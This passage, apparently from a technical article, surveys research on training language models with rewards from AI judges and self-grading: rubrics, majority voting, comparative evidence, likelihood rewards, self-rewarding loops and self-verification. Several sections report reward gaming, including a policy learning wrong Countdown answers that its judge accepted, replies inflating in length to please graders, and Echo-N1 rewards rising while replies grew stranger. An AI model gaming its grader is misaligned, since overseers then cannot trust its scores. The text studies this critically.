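With equal weights, $M_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of criteria, so using four criteria halves the typical error compared with using one. The three criteria in the career rubric, with weights 1, 2 and 3, give an $M_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of about 2.6.

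The weak point is the assumption that errors on different criteria are independent. A judge biased toward a confident tone may score a confident response too generously on every criterion, and adding criteria does not remove that shared error. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this. Their judge also grades all the criteria in one response, which makes shared errors more likely than separate calls would.

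They built four safeguards into the judging:

- The judge runs at a low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness, so the same reply gets similar grades each time.
- It must return its scores in a fixed format. A response that the program cannot read earns the policy zero, so garbled grades never turn into accidental rewards.
- It grades with the source passage in front of it, which gives it something to check claims against.
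- It also grades replies to questions outside the training set, to show whether the gains extend beyond the prompts used in training.

The average reward on such held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers from the same documents. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that this increase could partly reflect habits that this particular judge scores highly, since it graded both the training and test replies.

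Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points on GPQA's main set of hard science questions, by 2.8 on competition mathematics and by 0.9 on school mathematics. These gains are much smaller than the jump in the judge's scores, but they are better evidence of real improvement. The gains come from one training run, and nobody has yet compared the judge's grades with human ones.

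A model can also write a bad rubric. Ong and colleagues saw this when they tested a method that adds new criteria during training. For a video clip that contained no joke, the rubric writer first produced two criteria that rewarded replies for arguing that there was none, then added word-for-word copies of both that penalized the same thing. The copies canceled the originals, which lowered the advantage of three of the eight replies from +1.11 to 0 and raised that of two others from −0.79 to +1.08. The method's filter drops added criteria that give every reply the same score, but the copies' scores varied from reply to reply, so it kept them.

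### Agreement among samples

Agreement among a policy's own answers can serve as a reward without any standard of quality. If the policy answers a question eight times and five of the answers are "sarcasm", those five get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The most common answer in the sample is an estimate of the answer the policy is most likely to give, and training makes that answer more likely. This helps when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, but when the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the error.

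Free-form replies rarely match word for word, so a program cannot find the majority answer by counting identical replies. Ong and colleagues instead used a frozen copy of the starting model to pick the reply most consistent with the majority. The copy was given the question and the replies, but not the video or conversation they were about, so it could not check whether the majority answer fitted the evidence.

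Larger groups do not solve the problem. In a separate experiment, Ong and colleagues let the model adapt to unlabeled test questions by majority vote. On a test of following users' preferences, the model's score fell from 44.7% to 36.5% with voting among 4 replies, and to 18.3% with 16. On a test of recognizing sentiment, the score fell from 64.9 to 63.5 with 4 replies but rose to 68.8 with 16. More votes give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which helps only if that answer is usually right.

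The idea is a poor fit for open conversation, even in principle. The four replies about a stale career have no shared answer to converge on, and the most typical reply is the generic list.

### Verdicts, agreement and comparative evidence

Ong and colleagues also compared three ways of obtaining a reward under otherwise similar conditions. In the first, the frozen copy judged whether a single answer was correct, replying "yes" or "no". The second based the reward on agreement. The third was their own method, reinforcement learning with comparative evidence (RLCE), in which the frozen copy writes and checks tests, as in the earlier "Nice job" example. The table gives averages over three training runs.

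| Source of the reward | Intent | Sentiment | Humor | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Agreement among answers | 56.8 | 66.8 | 59.9 | 41.4 |
| Verdict on each answer alone | 57.3 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| Comparative evidence | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |

RLCE gives each answer $a$ the score

$$V(a) = \frac{\text{supporting tests that hold}}{\text{all supporting tests}} - \frac{\text{opposing tests that hold}}{\text{all opposing tests}}$$

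Suppose there are three tests for "praise" and three for "sarcasm", and the recording satisfies one of the first set and all of the second. "Praise" then scores 1/3 − 1 = −0.67, and "sarcasm" scores 1 − 1/3 = +0.67. Training uses only which answer wins, not the margin. An answer's score does not depend on how many replies gave it. The frozen model checks the tests without seeing the candidate answers. If it answers "unknown" to a test, that test does not count.

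The same network thus gives different verdicts depending on what it has to decide. Ong and colleagues looked at cases where the yes-or-no verdict had favored a wrong answer over a right one. RLCE ranked the right answer higher in 43% of these cases on humor and 50% on sentiment, partly because it combines several weak tests. As the number of tests rose from 1 to 12, the share of correct final verdicts rose from 56% to 66% on humor and from 54% to 69% on sentiment.

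Comparing answers with each other also helped. When Ong and colleagues replaced the paired tests with tests written for each answer separately, the score in single runs fell from 77.8% to 68.5% on preferences and from 59.6% to 56.6% on intent.

The table makes single verdicts look worse than they generally are. The judge in that row had to answer in one word, without reasoning, a scale or a rubric. It could also approve all or none of the four answers in a group, which would give GRPO no training signal from that group. RLCE uses many more model calls per question, and a single-score judge given as many calls might close some of the gap.

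The results are also uneven. On intent, RLCE's lead over the single verdict is smaller than the variation between RLCE's runs. On preferences, most of the gain comes from conversations in which users revealed their preferences indirectly. When users stated a preference outright, RLCE scored 61.6% and agreement scored 62.3%. Another language model graded the final answers on both benchmarks, so the scores depend partly on that model's judgment.

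### Likelihood as a reward

Likelihood-type rewards do not use a judging prompt. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (Hao, Liu and Mou, 2022) derives a reward from a language model trained only to imitate human text. The usual method for this training is teacher forcing, in which the model sees a human text up to some point and learns to predict the next token. The model assigns each possible token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

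Hao and colleagues assume that the people who wrote the training text chose each token with a probability proportional to $\exp(q(s,a))$, where $q(s,a)$ is the total reward a writer can expect after adding token $a$ to the text so far, $s$. A language model computes its probabilities from its logits $f(s,a)$ in the same way. Finding the values of $q$ that best fit the human text is therefore the same problem as teacher forcing, up to a constant, and the trained logits can serve as $q$.

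The expected total after a token equals the reward for that token plus the best total available from the next step. Subtracting the second part leaves the reward for the token itself:

$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \max_{a'} f(s+a,\,a')$$

Here $s+a$ is the text with the new token added. If the chosen token has a logit of 7, the reward is +2 when the highest logit at the next step is 5, and −2 when it is 9.

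This gives a reward for every token. Pan and colleagues distinguish token-level rewards from step-level rewards, given after each stage of the reasoning, and outcome-level rewards, given once at the end. The scores, win rates and rubrics described above are outcome-level when they grade a whole reply.

Adding up the token rewards shows what the method measures. The final token has no next step, so its reward is just its logit. Most of the terms then pair off, and the total for a reply of $T$ tokens is

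$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = f(s_1,a_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\Big[f(s_t,a_t) - \max_{a} f(s_t,a)\Big]$$

Each bracket is zero if the reply uses the language model's most probable token, and negative otherwise. A token half as probable as the top one lowers the reward by about 0.7. After the first token, a reply therefore loses reward only by being less predictable. An invented study described in familiar academic phrasing would lower the reward only a little, while a true but unusual suggestion could lower it a lot.

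A probability-weighted score uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible grades when asked about a reply's quality. A likelihood reward instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the reply. Agreement is closer to likelihood than to judgment because it also rewards what is probable, though it rewards a probable answer rather than probable wording.

Hao and colleagues tested their reward on dialogue. They fine-tuned a small model, T5-Base, on about 60,000 exchanges from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, and derived the reward from the fine-tuned model. They then trained the policy on a million lines from film subtitles, without the original responses. They evaluated its replies with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a reply shares with a human one.

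| Training | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog only | 8.96 | 3.69 |
| Plus imitation of the model's own replies to subtitles | 9.10 | 3.73 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with a learned, task-specific reward | 10.34 | 4.18 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the derived reward | 11.02 | 4.30 |
| Plus imitation of the real subtitle responses | 8.75 | 3.06 |

The derived reward gave the best BLEU score, but BLEU is a poor measure of conversation, since a good reply may share no words with the one a person gave. In the last row, real human responses from films made the score worse than no subtitles at all, probably because film dialogue differs from the everyday conversations in the test. The derived reward came from a model of DailyDialog, and the test replies came from DailyDialog too, so the gain may mainly show that the policy learned to sound more like that dataset.

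## Training a model on the scores it gives itself

A developer can train a model on its own grades either offline or online. In offline training, the model writes and grades a large batch of replies before it trains on any of them, as in the experiment that made self-grading well known. In online training, grading continues throughout, so each grade is for a reply the model has just written.

### The self-rewarding loop

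Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University published *Self-Rewarding Language Models* in 2024. They wanted the judge to improve along with the policy, so they used one network for both.

The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, a base model with no training in conversation, and taught it to answer prompts and to grade answers. They used data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the replies. To learn answering, the model imitated 3,200 top-ranked replies. Grading examples also needed written justifications and scores out of five, which Open Assistant lacks, so a version of the model trained only to answer wrote them. The researchers kept the examples whose scores put the replies in the same order as the human ranking, and they discarded some with a score of 4, which the model gave too often. That left 1,630 grading examples for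 training and 541 for testing.

The loop then ran as follows:

1. Another model writes new prompts in the style of the Open Assistant ones.
2. The policy writes four replies to each prompt.
3. The same weights grade every reply three times, and the replies with the best and worst averages become a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the new model goes back to step 2.

The first round produced 3,964 preference pairs and the second produced 6,942. Yuan and colleagues count the model before these rounds as the first iteration, so their "three iterations" include only two rounds of training on the model's own preferences.

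Two other models influenced the result. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had tuned with over a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2 compared the policy's replies every 200 training steps, and the researchers used its verdicts to decide when to stop. Every preference pair still came from the model's own replies and grades. But using Claude 2 to choose the stopping point could hide when those grades stop helping, which makes the experiment a weaker test of training a model on its own scores.

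### Better answers and longer ones

| | Before self-training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench: writing, role-play, humanities and similar | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Pairs of replies that the model ordered as people did | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
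| Average length of replies on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 varied requests, and GPT-4 decides whether the model's reply beats one from GPT-4 Turbo. MT-Bench has two-turn conversations, which GPT-4 grades out of 10. The model's scores on both rose with each round, and the final model ranked above Claude 2 (17.19% win rate) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%) on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred the final model to the one before it 47.7% of the time and the earlier one 12.5% of the time, and the rest were ties.

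That ranking is hard to trust fully, because the replies more than doubled in length and GPT-4 tends to rate longer replies higher. Yuan and colleagues name length as a possible factor but report no win rates corrected for it. They also checked GPT-4's judgments against human ones. Three authors at a time compared pairs of replies to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and the later models again won by larger margins. This supports the ranking somewhat, but 50 prompts is a small sample, and a rater who expects the trained model to write longer replies can often guess which reply is which.

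The gains were also almost entirely in open conversation. When the researchers sorted the AlpacaEval requests by topic, most categories improved, but mathematics and logical reasoning did not. Scores fell by about three points on GSM8K and four on the harder ARC science questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has, which is consistent with the model having no better access to the facts when it judges answers than when it writes them. They also note that the Open Assistant prompts contain few reasoning problems, so the loop gave the model little training on them.

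The judge's agreement with human rankings rose by 3 points over the two rounds, though part of that could be chance because the test set was small. The 1,630 grading examples had raised agreement far more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The examples also helped the policy. Without them, usable pairs stayed scarce, with only 429 in the second round. The policy still improved, but it fell further behind the full version with each round.

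Yuan's team trained the model to imitate 11,254 of its replies that it had given a perfect 5. The trained model won 29% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 30%. The model's grades were therefore useless for picking replies to copy, though they were quite useful for contrasting a better reply with a worse one. This is probably because the model could already write the top-scoring replies, whereas training on pairs also teaches it which habits to drop. Hancock and colleagues' much smaller chatbot had likewise gained nothing from imitating its own approved replies.

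Yuan and colleagues did not test for exploitation or safety. Later variants concentrate on keeping the judge reliable. For example, in Meta-Rewarding the model also grades its own gradings, and other methods reward consistency between rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives a theoretical analysis, but the reward in its iterative training is the log-probability that the model assigns to a reply, not a written grade.

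### Stored replies and fresh ones

An offline loop has a built-in delay. By the end of a round, the policy is still learning from pairs that an earlier version of it wrote, including mistakes it may no longer make. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, measured the cost of this delay. ("On-policy" means that the replies come from the policy as it is now.)

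"Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment" trained Llama 2 7B on human preferences about helpful conversation. The model learned to imitate the preferred replies and, when given both replies, to name the better one with a single letter, A or B. The paper then used two copies of this model. One was the policy, and the other stayed frozen as both the judge and the reference model that DPO requires. For each prompt, the policy wrote two replies, the frozen copy compared them in both orders, and DPO immediately updated the policy using the result. The one-letter verdict makes it practical to judge replies during training, because writing three justifications for every reply, as in "Self-Rewarding Language Models", would slow down every step.

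The table gives win rates on the first version of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares the replies with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They therefore cannot be compared with win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Preferences used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the model that has learned to answer and to judge) | 20.26% |
| Stored human preference pairs | 28.57% |
| Replies from the starting policy, compared by the judge | 32.03% |
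| Fresh replies, compared by the frozen copy | 44.88% |
| Fresh replies, compared by the current policy | 42.38% |

Fresh replies added almost 13 points, although the judge's choice matched human preference in only 68% of held-out pairs. Standard reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, trained on the same human preferences, reached 33.46%, and standard DPO reached 35.14%.

Using the policy's current weights as the judge, which is self-judging in the strict sense, worked in this experiment but did slightly worse than using the frozen copy.

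The form of the judgment also mattered. When Lee, Kim and colleagues used the same judge's probability of preferring the new reply to a stored good one as a numerical reward for PPO, the win rate was 28.46%, lower than with the ordinary reward model. Apparently, a model can be good enough at choosing between two replies and still give probabilities that make poor scores.

There are several reasons for caution. The method starts from 43,835 human comparisons, so the judge largely applies those preferences to new replies. When the researchers repeated the experiment with preferences from GPT-4, the advantage over standard DPO nearly vanished on AlpacaEval (80.75% against 80.25%), though a gap remained on MT-Bench (6.00 against 5.74). GPT-4 also did all the grading. Asked for the actor Chris Tucker's first film in one published example, two of the other methods answered in a single sentence.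 The self-trained model wrote a paragraph about his career and credited him with *Boomerang* and *Tommy*, neither of which he appeared in. Lee, Kim and colleagues present this as the richer answer, and a grader that does not check facts might also prefer it.

In their tests of social understanding, Ong and colleagues also used a baseline in which a frozen copy of the model judges new replies. They adapted it from Yuan's method but replaced the five-point score with a yes-or-no verdict and never updated the judge, so the baseline does not test Yuan's loop.

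### Letting the current model grade medical conversations

A frozen judge worked better for Lee, Kim and colleagues, but a larger, more recent experiment had the opposite result. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own rubric based on physicians' annotations. The policy wrote four replies per conversation, and a judge decided whether each reply met each criterion. GRPO used the share of points earned as the reward.

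In the first run, the judge was a frozen Qwen3-32B, the same model the policy started from. In later runs, the current policy was the judge. Training used 4,000 easier conversations, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies to 1,000 hard ones.

| Judge during training | Score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.147 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 0.446 |
| Current policy | 0.486 |
| Current policy, with more random sampling of its verdicts | 0.500 |

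Scoring with a frozen copy of the model produced most of the gain, and scoring with the current weights added 4 to 5 points. All the trained versions also beat OpenAI's o3, which scored 0.32, but their training used thousands of conversations from the same benchmark.

The two experiments may disagree about frozen judges because their judges reach verdicts differently. Qwen3-32B can reason at length before it decides whether a reply meets a criterion, and training had made the model better at long reasoning about medicine. The judge used by Lee, Kim and colleagues produced only one letter, which gives a model that writes better little opportunity to judge better. Chance could also explain the disagreement, because both gaps are small and neither comparison includes repeated runs.

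Using the policy as its own judge also let Ye and colleagues train with half as many processors and cut the time per training step by 25 to 35%. Each prompt had four replies to grade on about 11 criteria, or about 44 verdicts, and waiting for a separate judge had taken up 70 to 80% of each step.

Replies also grew to the maximum length allowed, a familiar side effect. They became more complete and took better account of the user's situation, but their communication score fell because they were less concise and less clear. That loss matters in a medical conversation, and it is visible only because the physicians' rubrics include communication as a separate category.

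### Puzzles and integrals

When a task has a right answer, researchers can check the self-judge during training. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* with Qwen 2.5 7B and GRPO. A fixed copy of the model received only the question and the final answer, with no reference solution, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". The policy's explanations could not influence the verdict because the judge did not receive them. Simonds and colleagues call this set-up "offline" because the judge does not change, but it is online in the sense used here because the judge grades new answers throughout training.

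The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. Finding it takes some search, while checking it takes two steps of arithmetic. With the best of four judging prompts, the policy improved by about 20% over the starting model, as much as it did when a program checked the answers. With the other three prompts, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

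On a set of simple integrals, the judge rejected about 10% of right answers and accepted about 10% of wrong ones, but the policy still improved. Errors of this size do little harm if they are random, because right answers still receive higher rewards on average. However, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose slowly during training, which suggests that the errors did not stay entirely random.

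The last task was the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a competition for university students. Qwen 2.5 7B generated practice problems, solved them and graded its own solutions. Its score leveled off at 43%, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement over the original model. They note that this is higher than GPT-4o's 42%, but a one-point difference isn't meaningful on an exam with only 20 problems.

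None of this carries over easily to dialogue. A model can check whether its answer to a Countdown puzzle hits the target by doing the sum, but it has no comparable way to check advice on a stale career. The case for self-grading in conversation has to rest on the experiments with open-ended requests. But language models gave all the scores that show a gain in the conversational experiments by Yuan, by Lee and Kim, and by Ye, apart from those for the 50 prompts that Yuan's team rated themselves.

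### Spreading one verdict over many words

In all of these experiments, each judgment applies to a whole reply. If a reply with five good ideas and one invented study gets a high grade, GRPO reinforces every word equally. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out from the judge's computation which words led to the grade.

Their judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy. It reads the conversation $x$, the reply $y$ and one criterion $c$ from a rubric, and outputs a verdict $z$, true or false. Inside the network, each token of the reply is a list of numbers, its embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$. The method computes how the log-probability of the verdict would change if those numbers changed slightly, and multiplies the result by the embedding itself:

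$$b_t = \mathbf{g}_t^{\top}\mathbf{e}_t, \qquad \mathbf{g}_t = \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t}\log p_{\text{judge}}(z\mid x,y,c)$$

The number $b_t$ is a rough estimate of how much the token contributed to the verdict, compared with an embedding of all zeros. It is rough because it extends the effect of a tiny change in a straight line to the complete removal of the token. A softmax then converts the contributions into shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the reply's reward:

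$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\eta)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\eta)}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y)$$

The parameter $\eta$ controls how widely the reward is spread across tokens, with a small value concentrating it on a few. One backward pass through the judge, the same kind used in ordinary training, computes all the contributions.

The policy update credits each token with its own reward and all the rewards after it, since early words shape what follows. Suppose a three-token reply earns a reward of 1, split among its tokens as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The credits are then 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average credit of all tokens in the group and divide by the standard deviation. If that average is 0.7, the first two tokens become more probable and the third becomes less probable, even though it helped to earn the reward. This is a side effect of comparing late tokens with early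 ones, and it would tend to affect the last words of any reply.

Spreading the reward across tokens improved scores in tests. The smallest policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 32.2 on HealthBench before training, 39.5 after ordinary GRPO and 44.5 with token-level rewards. Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.5, 47.8 and 51.1. Qwen3-30B graded these replies, and a second grader from another company, Mistral, ranked the three versions in the same order. On HealthBench and a second medical dataset, training with token-level rewards matched ordinary GRPO in a little over half as many steps.

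The method finds the words that influenced the judge, which may not be the words that deserved credit. If the judge awards a point for expert knowledge because it treats the invented study as real, the tokens describing that study will probably get the largest share of the credit, and training will reinforce the invention more strongly than ordinary GRPO would. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a traveler who has not chosen a destination asks about malaria tablets. They describe the trained model's reply as accurate, but it states that chloroquine does not work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, and a few lines later that chloroquine is effective against most strains of malaria.

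Their results on tasks with checkable answers give little support for self-judgment. In mathematics, the rewards came from a separately trained reward model. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the policy trained on its own verdicts scored 26.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### What a stronger judge adds

Zhang and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison between a self-judge and larger judges. They used their own method to train the same policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and varied only the judge. HealthBench and RaR-Medicine contain medical questions, and the other two datasets contain academic and scientific questions.

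| Dataset | Judge: frozen copy of the policy (1.5B) | Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | Judge: Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

Averaged over the four datasets, the untrained policy scores 34.3, the policy trained on its own judgments 44.6, and the policy trained on the 30B judge's 45.3. Using a judge with 20 times as many parameters thus added less than a point to a gain of about 10 points. The real difference may be smaller, because a Qwen3-30B model also graded the final replies and could favor a policy trained on similar verdicts.

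The rubrics explain much of this. Every question in these datasets comes with its own list of criteria, so the judge only has to recognize whether a reply about malaria mentions, say, the need to see a doctor, without knowing what else a good answer contains. A small model can often do that. The comparison shows that a self-judge loses little when someone else has written the criteria, but it doesn't show how much a self-judge would lose without a rubric. The closest evidence on that question is the Google study of summaries, in which a judge no larger than the policy did almost as well as a much larger one.

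Weaker judges give higher scores, even with a rubric. Ye and colleagues had three models grade the same replies by Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147, the larger open model Kimi K2 gave them 0.250, and Qwen3-32B itself gave them 0.288. Raising every reply's score by the same amount does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. Leniency does harm if the judge misses some kinds of fault more often than others, because the policy then learns to commit those faults. It also does harm if so many replies pass that the judge can no longer tell them apart.

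A model can also learn from a stronger judge's verdicts and then keep grading without that judge. Ye and colleagues added 1,000 examples of GPT-4.1's verdicts to the training data, so that the policy also trained on grading. This raised the score of the smaller Qwen3-8B from 0.354 to 0.380, with Qwen3-32B as the grader, but lowered the score of Qwen3-32B. The researchers guess that the larger model already graded well enough and that the extra task interfered. If so, a stronger teacher helps less as the policy improves, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

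Simonds and colleagues saw a bigger effect on the integration exam with GPT-4o as the judge. A policy of similar size rose from 50% to 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped because of cost. The result is not a fair comparison with the 43% from self-grading, because this policy was a different model that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning. GPT-4o itself scored only 42% on the exam, yet it improved a policy that was better at integrals, which implies that a judge can be useful without being able to write the answer. GPT-4o was also harder to fool than Qwen 2.5 7B and depended less on the exact wording of the judging prompt.

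A capable language model can still be a poor judge of conversation. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained a dialogue model for emotional conversation, used leading language models to judge whether replies sounded human. The reward kept rising while the replies became stranger, and *Echo-N1* ended up training its own judge for this quality. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained on a language model's grades earned steadily higher rewards but won none of their comparisons with the alternatives, and their replies filled up with needless affirmations and irrelevant details.

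## Why a model might judge replies better than it writes them

The case for letting a model learn from its own grades rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Recognizing a good reply is easier than writing one.
2. The model has this advantage over its own replies, including its mistakes.
3. Training on the grades carries the advantage into the policy.

### What the judge has to get right

Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 48 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. If the judge instead accepted 90% of the wrong answers, it would accept 36 of them, and the share of accepted answers that are right would fall to 57%, below the 60% the model achieves without a judge.

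Let $p$ be the share of right answers before judging and $p'$ the share among accepted answers. If the judge accepts a proportion $a$ of right answers and $b$ of wrong ones, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

In the first case the odds of a right answer start at 1.5 to 1 and double to 3 to 1. The odds improve only because the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so if $a$ equals $b$ they stay the same, however strict or lenient the judge is.

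A judge can be useful even if it is less accurate than the writer. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 85% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the judge's verdicts are correct only 83.5% of the time, but 96% of the answers it accepts are right. Conversely, if a model is right 20% of the time, a judge that rejects everything gives the correct verdict 80% of the time but is useless. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. It exceeds 50% exactly when the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

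The gain is also limited. If the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict, a policy that has learned to write only accepted answers gets the full reward for all of them, including the 25% that are wrong, so another round of training with that judge teaches it nothing.

### Recognizing a good answer

Checking an answer is easier than producing one for different reasons in different tasks. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between the two. A computational gap exists when a solution takes a long search to find but only a few steps to check, as in the Countdown puzzles. A factual gap exists when a model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can tell good prose from bad without being able to write it. Judging the career replies involves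 all three, because the judge has to count the ideas, check whether the cited study exists, and decide which advice would help.

Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap with invented facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They trained eight open models on sentences such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", then asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. Models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

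Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognize the answers for the least documented events. They could recognize but not produce the answers for events with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for well-documented events. A self-judge therefore has an advantage mainly on facts that the model has learned well enough to recognize but not to produce. Facts about an obscure psychological study are probably too thinly documented to be among them.

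Training can also damage a judge's factual knowledge without the damage showing in the model's answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training sentences did not include the information that the old answer had become false, and ordinary text about a changed fact often omits it too.

How well a model judges depends as much on the form of the question as on its subject. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares three tasks on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro and the competition problems in MATH. Picking the right answer from a list of options was much easier for models than producing it. Judging whether a single answer was right, without a reference answer, was almost as hard as answering, and smaller models were worse at it. A model judging its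 own replies rarely has the easier task of picking from a list that always includes a right answer, because the four replies it sampled may all be wrong.

For some questions, checking an answer is no easier than writing one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of how to solve climate change. Evaluating a proposal may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change.

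### Judging its own answers

A model may easily reject a wrong answer that a researcher made up, but its own wrong answers may be harder to reject because it already treated them as plausible when it wrote them. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether models could recognize flaws in their own answers. They fine-tuned each model on human examples of three tasks: answering a question about a text, saying whether an answer has flaws, and writing a critique of it. In one example, the model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. A single network learned all three tasks, so the judge had no information from training that the writer lacked.

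To compare the skills on one scale, they drew two answers to the same question and used the model to choose between them:

- The generator's score is the average quality of its answers.
- The discriminator's score is the quality of the answer that the model rates as less likely to have flaws.
- The critique score is the quality of the answer with the less serious critique. On the summaries, people decided which critiques were valid and how serious they were.

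They then compared the chosen answer with an ordinary one. A discriminator that chooses at random would score 50% on these comparisons, and a perfect one would score 75%, because half the time its choice is the ordinary answer itself, which counts as half a win.

Answers chosen with the discriminator or with critiques were better than the average answer on every task except those the model could not do at all. This is direct evidence that a network can contain information about the quality of its own answers that it does not use when writing them. However, the networks had learned to spot flaws from human labels, so the result doesn't show that a model without that training would do as well.

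Selecting outputs with the discriminator worked better than selecting them with critiques on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models became more capable, and Saunders and colleagues conclude that larger models still have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. A self-judge that must justify its grade may leave out that knowledge. It also lacks a check used in this experiment, where people discarded invalid critiques. But a verdict without a justification can be right for the wrong reason. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws.

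In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested versions of FLAN-T5, a small Google model, without special training in judging. They asked each version to write a sentence using four given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and then to say whether the sentence met the requirement. The models judged more accurately than they wrote, by about 15% in the smaller versions. But this compares two raw percentages, so the reject-everything problem applies, and checking for four words is unusually easy judging.

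The signal was weaker on tasks closer to ordinary writing. Pang and colleagues had the model choose the better of two summaries or translations, and its choices had correlations of 0.16 to 0.29 with three standard automatic measures. The paper describes self-evaluation as reliable on this basis, but correlations this low are weak support for that claim.

The best-known evidence against this advantage comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. Accuracy fell for nearly every model and test:

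| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the model from revising anything that was already right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% in mathematics and 89.7% in common sense. The models could improve wrong answers but could not identify them. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one.

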